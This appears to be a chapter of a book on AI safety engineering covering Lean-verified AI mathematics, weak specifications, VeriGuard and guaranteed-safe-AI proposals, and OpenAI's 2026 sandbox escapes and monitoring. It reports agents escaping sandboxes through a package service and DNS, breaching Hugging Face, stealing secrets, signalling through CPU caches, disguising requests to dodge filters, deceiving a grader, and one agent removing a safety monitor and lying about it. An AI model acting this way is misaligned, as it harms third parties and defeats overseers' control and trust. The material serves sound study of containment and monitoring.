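The manuscripts cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, but a human referee can spend months on one difficult paper.

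Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. One of the formalised results concerns the Riemann zeta function, written ζ, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the interesting zeros on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. The model claims something weaker:

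for every complex number s with real part above 7/8, ζ(s) ≠ 0

Until then, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing strip at the edge of the region. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines. Someone outside OpenAI has already repeated the Lean check.

OpenAI was less confident about the results without Lean proofs and warned in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science and combinatorics papers. Three manuscripts did have issues, and OpenAI withdrew them less than 24 hours after release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more.

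OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problem, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a *Scientific American* report that credits experts. Lean is good at catching this kind of mistake, because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the step before it.

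Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell argues that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The few people able to judge this work could then have started with papers whose steps they didn't need to check.

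### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The check is just as good if the two numbers were a lucky guess.

Lean does something similar for arguments. It treats every claim as a type and a proof of the claim as an object of that type. Just as an ordinary type checker rejects a name where a function expects an amount, Lean rejects a proof of one claim where the argument needs a proof of another. Here is a complete Lean theorem:

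```
theorem use_rule (A B : Prop) (h : A → B) (a : A) : B := h a
```

The part before `:=` is the statement. A and B are any two claims, `h` is a proof that A implies B, `a` is a proof of A, and the conclusion is B. The part after `:=` is the proof, which uses `h` as a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B and applies it to `a`. If the writer had supplied a proof of some other claim instead of `a`, the types wouldn't match and Lean would reject the theorem.

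Lean's kernel, a program of several thousand lines, makes this decision. Everything else, including the language model that wrote the proof, does not need to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished proof. The kernel is small enough for experts to study, as Anderson required of a reference monitor, and the model stays outside the trusted base.

A small kernel can check very large proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing some 13 million lines of code. Nobody will read all of it, but Quanta Magazine reports that experts consider the formalisation a success. Such checking also finds mistakes that human referees missed. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

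Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of checking, because the kernel can check a supplied proof without having to determine whether the claim is true. It therefore rejects even a true claim if it comes without a valid proof.

Unlike AgentSpec's rules, the kernel works on things nobody foresaw. It checks a proof that uses a method no mathematician has thought of in the same way as any other proof. But people still have to decide in advance which statement the model should prove.

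### What people still have to trust

When Lean accepts a theorem, four things could still be wrong.

- **The kernel.** A bug could let an invalid proof through, and proof kernels have had bugs. Running the proof through a second checker, written by different people, makes this much less likely to matter.
- **The axioms.** Most Lean proofs use only three standard axioms. A model could add another that assumes what it was supposed to prove, or leave a gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Both tricks are easy to detect, since Lean can list everything a theorem depends on. When OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, the repository reported zero uses of `sorry`, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).
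- **The definitions.** A theorem about ζ is worthless if the file defines ζ as some other function. Even respectable definitions can surprise a reader. In Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, 1/0 equals 0, so a formula with a division in it may not mean what it seems to mean.
- **The match with the intended claim.** The formal statement may be weaker than the claim in the paper, or about something slightly different.

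The kernel doesn't help with the last two. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were less concerned about the zeta result, because its statement is short and uses Mathlib's definition of ζ. A number theorist who knows some Lean could read it quickly. A result that needs many new definitions takes longer to review, and the reviewer has to understand both the mathematics and the formal language.

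A proof can also depend on other results that have not been confirmed. One of the October papers claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the argument uses two other new, unconfirmed theorems from the same release. A Lean proof of this claim would have to include proofs of both theorems or list them as assumptions, and a reader who missed the assumptions would think the result was more secure than it is.

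Mistakes in translation can be common. In May 2026, Meta published what it presented as formalisations of 26 textbooks, which Quanta Magazine describes as riddled with errors. Many of these errors were presumably wrong statements or definitions, since Lean would have rejected invalid steps. The TauCeti project, which develops mathematics in Lean, has AI reviewers look for wrongly formalised statements and for vacuous ones, which are true only because their conditions can never hold. The reviewers may well find some, but the check then relies on a learned model again, for errors that the kernel can't detect.

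### A valid proof of a different argument

A formal statement can be right even though the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school exercise. The claim is that the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT, running on GPT-6 Astra, a false proof that used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked for the argument in Lean. ChatGPT found the correct factors and returned a valid proof, so a user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was fine.

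Something similar happened with a much bigger result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The model's answer is that a solution can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues compared the two. According to one lemma in the paper, bounds on m + 4 derivatives of a function are enough to control m derivatives of the result. The closest Lean theorem requires bounds on m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. Elsewhere, the Lean proof establishes a different bound on the pressure by a substantially different argument.

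None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

How much the mismatch matters depends on what people want from the check. If they want to know whether the theorem is true, the Lean proof is enough, provided its statement and definitions are right. If they want to understand why it is true, or reuse a lemma from the paper, they are relying on text that Lean hasn't checked. Similarly, an agent might deliver a program with a formal proof and a summary in plain English. The checker confirms the proof but not the summary, which may be all that a busy manager reads.

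Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than telling whether a program will ever finish, which no computer can do for every program. This means that no conventional program can resolve the ambiguities in every text. But the result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translation fails in practice, and mathematicians translate plenty of ordinary theorems without trouble.

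### The specification problem

To prove a program correct, someone has to write a specification, a formal statement of what the program is supposed to do. This is harder than it looks, even for a program that sorts a list of numbers. A first attempt might require only that the output is in order:

for all positions i < j, out[i] ≤ out[j]

A program that always returns an empty list is useless, but the proof that it satisfies this specification is valid, because an empty list contains no pair of numbers that could be in the wrong order.

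Suppose the specification also requires the output to be as long as the input. The program can now return [0, 0, 0] when the input is [3, 1, 2]. If every number in the output must also appear in the input, the program can return [1, 1, 1]. The condition that was missing is that every value appears equally often in both lists:

for every value v, count(v, out) = count(v, in)

With this condition and the original one, the only correct output for [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3]. The specification still doesn't limit the program's running time and, depending on the language, may not stop the program from sending a copy of the list to a third party.

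An agent can exploit a weak specification without bad intentions. If it revises its code until the checker accepts it, the first version to pass may be a trivial one. The models that Lunghi and colleagues tested removed the Semgrep alerts on their code in much the same way, without making the code secure.

A good specification, on the other hand, also protects against deliberate sabotage. In the earlier example, a refund program sends one payment in a thousand to a different account. A specification could require every approved refund to go, once and in full, to the payment method on the order. No proof can exist for a program that breaks this rule, however well the agent hides the diversion. Static analysis offers no comparable guarantee. But the proof doesn't show that the refunds should have been approved. If the shop's agent approved one because a customer lied about a broken vase, the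 verified program will still pay it.

### What a verified program costs

Until recently, the main reason not to write machine-checked proofs was the labour. The classic example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. Designing and writing the code took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which roughly 9 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Even without those 9, proving the code correct took five times as much work as designing and writing it.

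The team also had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and some assembly code were correct. The specification ran to about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the program. Anyone who wants to know what the proof guarantees has to understand those lines, which takes a lot of work.

Language models have reduced the work of writing machine-checked proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met the specifications. The specifications were written in Dafny, Verus (an extension of Rust) or Lean. Dafny and Verus leave most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, and the writer adds hints where the solver gets stuck. In Lean, the writer usually has to supply more of the proof.

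| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Add missing hints to finished Dafny programs, 2024 models | 68% |
| The same task, 2025 models | 96% |
| Write a program and its proof in Dafny | 82% |
| Write a program and its proof in Verus | 44% |
| Write a program and its proof in Lean | 27% |

The problems differed between the languages, so the last three rows don't measure the languages alone. Most of the tasks were also small compared with real software.

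Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks that Ye and colleagues published in 2025, also tests whether models can write the specification. The best model wrote a correct and complete specification about half the time, but succeeded with fewer than one proof in twenty.

These figures are almost certainly out of date. Anthropic needed 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and in November it announced that the same job now took 30 hours. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that two of OpenAI's October results each had a Lean proof one day after the model produced the original argument. Large programs have messier specifications than research mathematics and more parts that interact. Still, models that can produce these proofs can probably prove that a refund program follows a given rule.

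The specification score should worry people more than the other Verina score. The checker rejects a bad proof, and the model can try again, but the checker can't catch a specification that is well formed but wrong, because it has nothing to compare it with. As proofs become easier to produce, people will have to spend their time on specifications, and a model that produces a thousand verified programs in a day also produces a thousand specifications that someone has to read.

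### VeriGuard: a proof about the policy

One way to keep the reading manageable is to verify the small program that watches an agent and leave the agent's own work unverified. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, built a system at Google that works like this:

1. The user states a rule in plain language, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company. A language model turns it into a policy written in Python and, separately, into formal constraints.
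2. A model looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading.
3. A model writes tests, and the system revises the policy until it passes.
4. Nagini, a conventional verifier for Python, tries to prove that the policy meets the constraints. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model.
5. When the agent is about to act, a language model extracts the details that the policy needs, and the policy allows or refuses the action.

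The proof in step 4 has a standard form:

{C_pre} p {C_post}

If the conditions C_pre hold when the policy p starts, then C_post holds when it finishes. For the email rule, C_post might be that the policy returns "allow" only if every recipient on the list it received has a company address.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents with hidden instructions, false memories and similar tricks. Without a defence, about half of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded. None succeeded with VeriGuard, or when a language model instead judged whether each action followed the rules. But the agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard than with the AI judge. Gemini completed 67% rather than 52%, and Claude completed 85% rather than 68%.

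It is unclear how much the formal proofs contributed. When the researchers added the components one at a time, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate fell to zero before they added step 4. The proof may still be worth having because it could prevent rare errors that the benchmark doesn't contain, but these results can't show that it does.

On average, 11.9% of attacks still succeeded when VeriGuard only reported the broken rule to the agent and requested a new plan. Practically none succeeded when it also blocked the offending tool call, and the agent still completed 63% of its tasks.

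The weakest part of the guarantee is step 5. The proof shows that the policy decides correctly about the list of recipients it receives, but a language model makes the list. In one example from VeriGuard's prompts, the text gives one person's email address and mentions a second person only by name. The expected output includes both addresses, so the model has to guess the second. If the real recipient is somebody else with that name, a verified policy will approve an email to an outsider. An attacker's text could also mislead the model. Miculicich and colleagues use a model here because an agent's data can be unstructured. Where the tool call has a separate field for recipients, ordinary code can read it instead, as in FORGE and Agent-C.

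Step 1 has the same weakness as the Cedar pipeline. Language models write both the policy and the constraints that Nagini checks it against, so Nagini would not detect a misreading that affects both. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user confirming that the constraints match what they meant, which requires reading logical conditions as well as rules.

### Guaranteed safe AI

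VeriGuard's proof is about what a Python function returns. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs about what an AI system does to the world. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model
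- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system stays within the specification, if the world model is right

Suppose an AI system decides when the batteries on an electricity network should charge. The world model consists of the equations for the network and a range of possible demand. The specification requires the voltage and frequency to stay within limits. Before the batteries follow a schedule, the verifier has to prove that the schedule keeps the network within these limits for any demand in the range. The AI system that proposes the schedule can be arbitrarily complicated, because the proof is about the schedule and doesn't depend on how the system produced it. As in Lean, an untrusted model searches and a small program checks what it finds.

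The guarantee can also be a probability. If 𝒲 is a set of world models that experts consider possible, the verifier might have to show that

for every W in 𝒲, the probability of harm under W is at most ε

where ε is a risk that people have agreed to accept.

Critics object that nobody has an adequate formal model of people or societies. Engineers know the equations for a power line, but nobody has equations for how a lonely person will react to six months of conversation with a chatbot, or how a market will react to a million trading agents. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world those symbols are supposed to describe. He adds that even with a good model of the human body, predictions about a real patient would need far more detailed measurements than anyone can take. A proof based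 on a poor model may be worse than no proof if people trust it more than they would have trusted a guess.

Defenders of the proposal reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can allow for a wide range of human behaviour and require the system to be safe across that whole range. AI systems could help write much larger models than people could write alone, and experts could examine the results. Besides, any argument that an AI system is safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

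The more possibilities a world model leaves open, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. If the model allows for any reaction to any email, the verifier can't prove that any email is harmless, so the agent isn't allowed to send any. Allow-lists and sound static analysers face the same trade-off, which gets worse as the domain becomes less predictable.

The proposal is therefore much more convincing for power networks than for general assistants. It could also work for parts of an assistant's job. A file system is simple enough to model, so the folder agent could be required to prove that it never deletes the only copy of a file. But no one knows how to write a specification that rules out misleading summaries of those files.

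## Sandboxes and network isolation at OpenAI in 2026

A sandbox only limits what an agent's code can reach, so developers can use one without first defining good behaviour. OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, and in July and September 2026 it found that agents had escaped. Its reports describe which safeguards failed, who noticed and how long staff took to react, so they are some of the best evidence on how well isolation contains very capable agents.

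### Four layers

The sandbox runs the code and commands that the language model produces, but not the model itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sandbox as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. If an agent writes a Python script that draws a chart from a sales file, for example, up to four layers can surround the script.

| Layer | What it blocks | What could get past it |
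|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Opening files or using system functions that the chart doesn't need | A permission that is too broad, or a flaw in the operating system's kernel |
| Container | Seeing or changing the files and programs of other containers | A flaw in the kernel, which all containers on the machine share |
| Virtual machine | Reaching the physical computer, even after taking over the kernel inside | A flaw in the software that runs virtual machines, or in the hardware |
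| Firewall | Connecting to any address that isn't on a list | A flaw in a service that is on the list |

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to files, memory and devices. Containers use few resources because they share one kernel, but a script that exploits a flaw in it may reach everything on the machine. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer, with its own kernel. A script that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine and must exploit another flaw to reach the real one. The firewall is outside the virtual machine, so it can block connections even when the script controls everything inside.

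These layers in effect form an allow-list, so nobody has to recognise a dangerous command. But they don't check what the script does with the resources it is allowed to reach. It could draw a misleading chart, or delete the sales file if it has write access.

Each layer acts as a reference monitor, but most are far too large to meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. Exceptions to network isolation add more code that has to be trusted. For example, a coding agent usually has to install software packages, so its sandbox needs a connection to a service that supplies them. If that service has a flaw, the agent may be able to exploit it to escape the sandbox.

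### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from passing on the information its user gives it. For example, a customer might run somebody else's program on confidential data and want none of it to reach the program's owner. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program can hide some of the data in the amount of the bill, if the owner charges the customer. It can also alternate between heavy computation and pauses, which makes another program on the same computer run slower and faster. That program could read the pattern as ones and zeros. Lampson called such a route, which nobody designed to carry information, a covert channel.

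Any shared resource can become a covert channel if one program can affect it and another can measure the effect. Lampson thought a system could close these channels in principle, for instance by slowing a program down so that its workload reveals nothing, but he expected the cost to be high. A cheaper option is to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity:

leaked bits = capacity in bits per second × time in seconds

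At one bit per second, a program could leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes, but would take about 250,000 years to leak a terabyte of model weights. Limiting the rate at which data can leak therefore protects large files much better than it protects passwords or short messages.

Lampson also held that if a confined program can call a second program that isn't trustworthy, the second must be confined too, because otherwise the first can use it to send information out. The service that supplied software packages to the agents in OpenAI's sandboxes in 2026 was a second program of this kind. It had internet access, while many of the agents had none of their own.

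### Warnings from May to July

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had escaped their sandboxes through previously unknown flaws in the package service, which OpenAI had allowed them to use. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The agents were looking for answers to the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but they had turned the package service into a message board. An impossible task and plenty of time can be enough to make an agent look for weaknesses in its sandbox, even if it has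 no hostile goal.

OpenAI had several chances to notice this earlier. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service. Around that time, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. However, the leaders who handled the security response in July didn't know about the message board or its significance.

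On 27 June, a security tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the cybersecurity test and found that agents were communicating through the package service and using it to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents then used the package service so heavily that it broke down on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared passwords and blocked the flaws they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were using the rebuilt service to access the internet again.

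The repair fixed particular flaws, but the service still connected the sandboxes to the outside world. Rules that people write after a failure usually have this weakness. It was worse here because the agents could immediately look for the next flaw and tell one another when they found it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June therefore comes mainly from the company itself.

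### The alert of 19 July

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. It flagged unusual requests on OpenAI's own systems from accounts linked to the package service. OpenAI attributes the alert to its "cybersecurity monitoring tool" but doesn't state whether the tool used fixed rules or a learned model, either of which could flag such activity. The accounts' activity triggered the alert, rather than anything in the agents' written reasoning.

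Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It later reconstructed the intrusion from its own records in a technical account that Fortune (2026) covered. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, when its responders found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced some of these credentials. If the agents had left OpenAI's internal systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done.

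Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool's alerts, so the tool came close to failing Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

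Several safeguards that might have helped were not running. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, because they would have prevented the test from measuring what the models could do. The agents also ran without the instructions that customers' agents receive and without "auto-review", in which a second model examines tool calls that need special permission. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its customer software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

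OpenAI's reasoning monitors, which read what a model writes while it works on a problem, covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. The need for accurate measurement doesn't explain this gap very well, because a monitor that only reads and raises alerts can leave the score unchanged, unlike a classifier that blocks answers.

### Two and a half hours in September

OpenAI strengthened both kinds of safeguard after July. Its conventional measures included virtual machines for untrusted code and separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and around the cluster. It also added controls to stop agents from changing their own network boundaries, and more tripwires based on deception. A typical tripwire is a fake password that no legitimate task needs, so any use of it is suspicious. A tripwire can catch an agent even if nobody predicted how it would get in,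 but only if the agent touches it.

In its post of 18 August, OpenAI said the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it restored them one at a time, after checking whether each could operate safely.

The company also extended its AI-based monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which study the agent's tool calls and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the run.

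On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses. The agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post, a task unrelated to security, and its search tool hadn't helped. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives the times from OpenAI's report of 25 September, and Yeniçağ's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekaları DNS protokolü üzerinden internete sızdı* reports that staff ended the run manually.

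| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent receives an answer from outside | 12 minutes before |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system issues an alert of the highest priority | 0 |
| 10:05 | A person acknowledges the alert | 3 minutes |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run manually | 2 hours 32 minutes |

These times agree with the rounded figures in Clubic's *Après un nouvel incident, OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles*, which reports that the alert arrived in less than 15 minutes, the acknowledgement came three minutes later, and the manual stop came two and a half hours after the alert.

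Detection worked well, but the system never stopped the run automatically, as it should have. Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026) adds that it wasn't clear whether the staff were supposed to stop it themselves. The August rule probably covered this run, in which case the pause was due by about 10:35 and came two hours late.

The harm seems to have been small this time. The agent sent the chatbot 18 further questions, failed to identify the author and admitted this to the user. But a capable agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. On 19 July, the agents took over the cluster less than two hours after the theft of the stored secrets.

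A second detector, for unusual address lookups, could have helped, but its configuration excluded this environment. The logs did contain the lookups. When OpenAI staff searched the logs afterwards, they found other cases of outside access that the company had rated as less serious than they were. OpenAI then added two independent blocks and limited lookups to an approved list of domains.

Both incidents support the earlier worry that an agent will treat a refusal as an obstacle. Origo describes another example. The security researcher Rowan Howard-Jones found that agents linked to OpenAI had probed a United Nations statistics system more than 16,000 times between April and June, looking for public economic data. When the agents suspected that a filter was blocking them, they split up and disguised their requests, although according to his research there was no filter.

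### Training without the live internet

After the September incident, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, along with testing and other work in which the models used tools. It resumed this work on 1 October, and on 23 October it announced that all frontier training and most testing would run without live internet access.

The agents can still practise browsing. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents have browsers and coding tools and may communicate only with authorised agents. The September agent already had a stored copy of the web, so the main changes were to apply the restriction to all frontier training and to strengthen the barriers around it.

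Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) lists restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity checks, traffic filters, separate network segments and systems that stop a run when they detect dangerous activity among OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the outermost layer as a barrier that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. An agent that escapes its virtual machine should still be unable to reach a website.

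A stored web also makes some tasks impossible because the pages they need are missing, and impossible tasks drove much of the behaviour in July. OpenAI is trying to train its models to recognise a broken task and stop, which would help, but that changes the model, not the sandbox.

The separation from the internet isn't complete. OpenAI kept some connections for performance data, logs and identity checks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A full air gap, with no connection at all, would be more secure. But *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who says research teams would then have to work at data centres around the world. He doubts the extra security would be worth it.

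OpenAI tested the new design by having teams of its own agents try to get past the barriers. The agents worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure and had access to code and configuration details. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens.

The agents escaped from virtual machines. They also found flaws in "almost every one" of the services that still had outside connections, which gave them limited internet access. In another test, agents on separate virtual machines had to exchange secrets without a network. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports that they succeeded through their shared processor hardware. This is an example of Lampson's confinement problem, and a firewall can't solve it because the information never crosses the network.

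These results show what agents can do when testers direct them to break out and give them the plans, but not how often an agent would try this on its own or whether it would succeed with less information. Still, the special conditions shouldn't reassure OpenAI too much, because the July agents found several unknown flaws without any instruction to leave their sandboxes.

OpenAI has fixed many of the flaws and contributed repairs to the Linux kernel and other widely used software. Diario TI notes that outside evaluators hadn't verified all the fixes. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says that its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is weaker than claiming that no route existed. An agent might still get out and set off an alarm, so the safety of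 the design depends partly on the monitors and on how quickly a person or program stops the run.

Anthropic introduced a similar restriction about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic limited live internet access for its newest models, while TechCentral.ie reports more narrowly that it ended live web access in internal evaluations.

### Would a reasoning monitor have done better?

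OpenAI says that if the version of its reasoning monitor deployed in August had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company doesn't say how many false alarms that version would have raised on the same tests. When it reviewed old training runs, OpenAI had also used hindsight to make its monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour, and it isn't clear whether the deployed version included those improvements.

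The claim also needs comparing with the alerts that OpenAI did receive.

| Date | What set off the alert | Rules or learned model? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network | Not stated | Staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Trouble with the package service | Not stated | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed two days later |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Not stated | Staff began stopping tests after about five and a half hours |
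| 20 September | Contact with an outside chatbot | Not stated | Staff stopped the run after about two and a half hours |

OpenAI received the first of these alerts two weeks before the breach at Hugging Face and the second six days before. An alert one day before the breach would have come later than both. Another alarm would have helped only if people had taken it more seriously than the earlier ones, so a lack of alarms wasn't the main problem.

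There is reason to think they would have. Scanning a network is normal in a test of hacking skills, so the alert of 27 June was easy to dismiss. The agents' reasoning was much harder to misread. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company, that this was arguably unauthorised and that it wanted the solution anyway. A monitor could have shown the person on call this sentence, which explains what was wrong in a way that a list of network connections doesn't. OpenAI also ran its auto-review system on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, though this result is also weakened by being retrospective.

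Reasoning monitors depend on models continuing to write down what they are doing. Fortune (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, that found a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. The July agents were very open about theirs. Some tried to deceive the test's automatic grader and said so in their reasoning, and none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors read. But a model that has learned to hide its intentions might leave much less evidence in those logs.

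Conventional safeguards don't depend on an agent being open about its plans. A firewall blocks a forbidden connection even if the agent lies about its plan or writes nothing. Account and network records can also reveal an intrusion when the agent's reasoning doesn't. These records are cheap to collect, whereas OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

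An AI-based monitor also needs conventional protection. The Vanguard USA mentions an incident, made public on 21 October, in which an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about it. Isolation can keep the monitor and its records out of an agent's reach. The monitor, in turn, can look for activity that isolation can't block. For example, OpenAI added checks for communication through the processor to its monitoring after its agents exchanged secrets that way.

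In September, conventional software could probably have helped most between the alert and the shutdown. Without making any judgement about the agent, a program can start a timer when a severe alert arrives and end the run if nobody has ruled out a real problem after 30 minutes. Occasionally, a false positive would interrupt an expensive training run. In August, OpenAI said it was working on software that would end a test if staff didn't respond to an alert within a short time. But in September somebody responded within three minutes and the run still went on, so the timer has to keep running after someone acknowledges the alert, until they decide what to do about it.

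## Activity logs: what is recorded and who can read it

When OpenAI's staff looked for other cases of outside access after the September incident, the evidence was already in their logs. An activity log is a running record of what an agent does. An ordinary program can write one without any rule about what is harmful, so the log can capture actions that nobody foresaw. But it can't stop those actions, and it helps only if it contains the right details and somebody reads them.

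### One cancelled order

Suppose a customer complains that the shop's agent cancelled the wrong order. She wanted to return some headphones, order 5521, and keep a coat, order 5512. The log of her session looks like this:

| Time | Tool and arguments | Result | Policy decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | `confirm_identity(customer=208)` | Confirmed | Allow |
| 14:02:14 | `list_orders(customer=208)` | 5512 (coat), 5521 (headphones) | Allow: identity confirmed |
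| 14:03:40 | `ask_to_cancel(order=5521)` | Customer clicked "yes" | Allow |
| 14:03:42 | `cancel_order(order=5512)` | Cancelled | Allow: customer agreed |

Every entry also has a session number, the account the agent was using, and the versions of the model and the rules.

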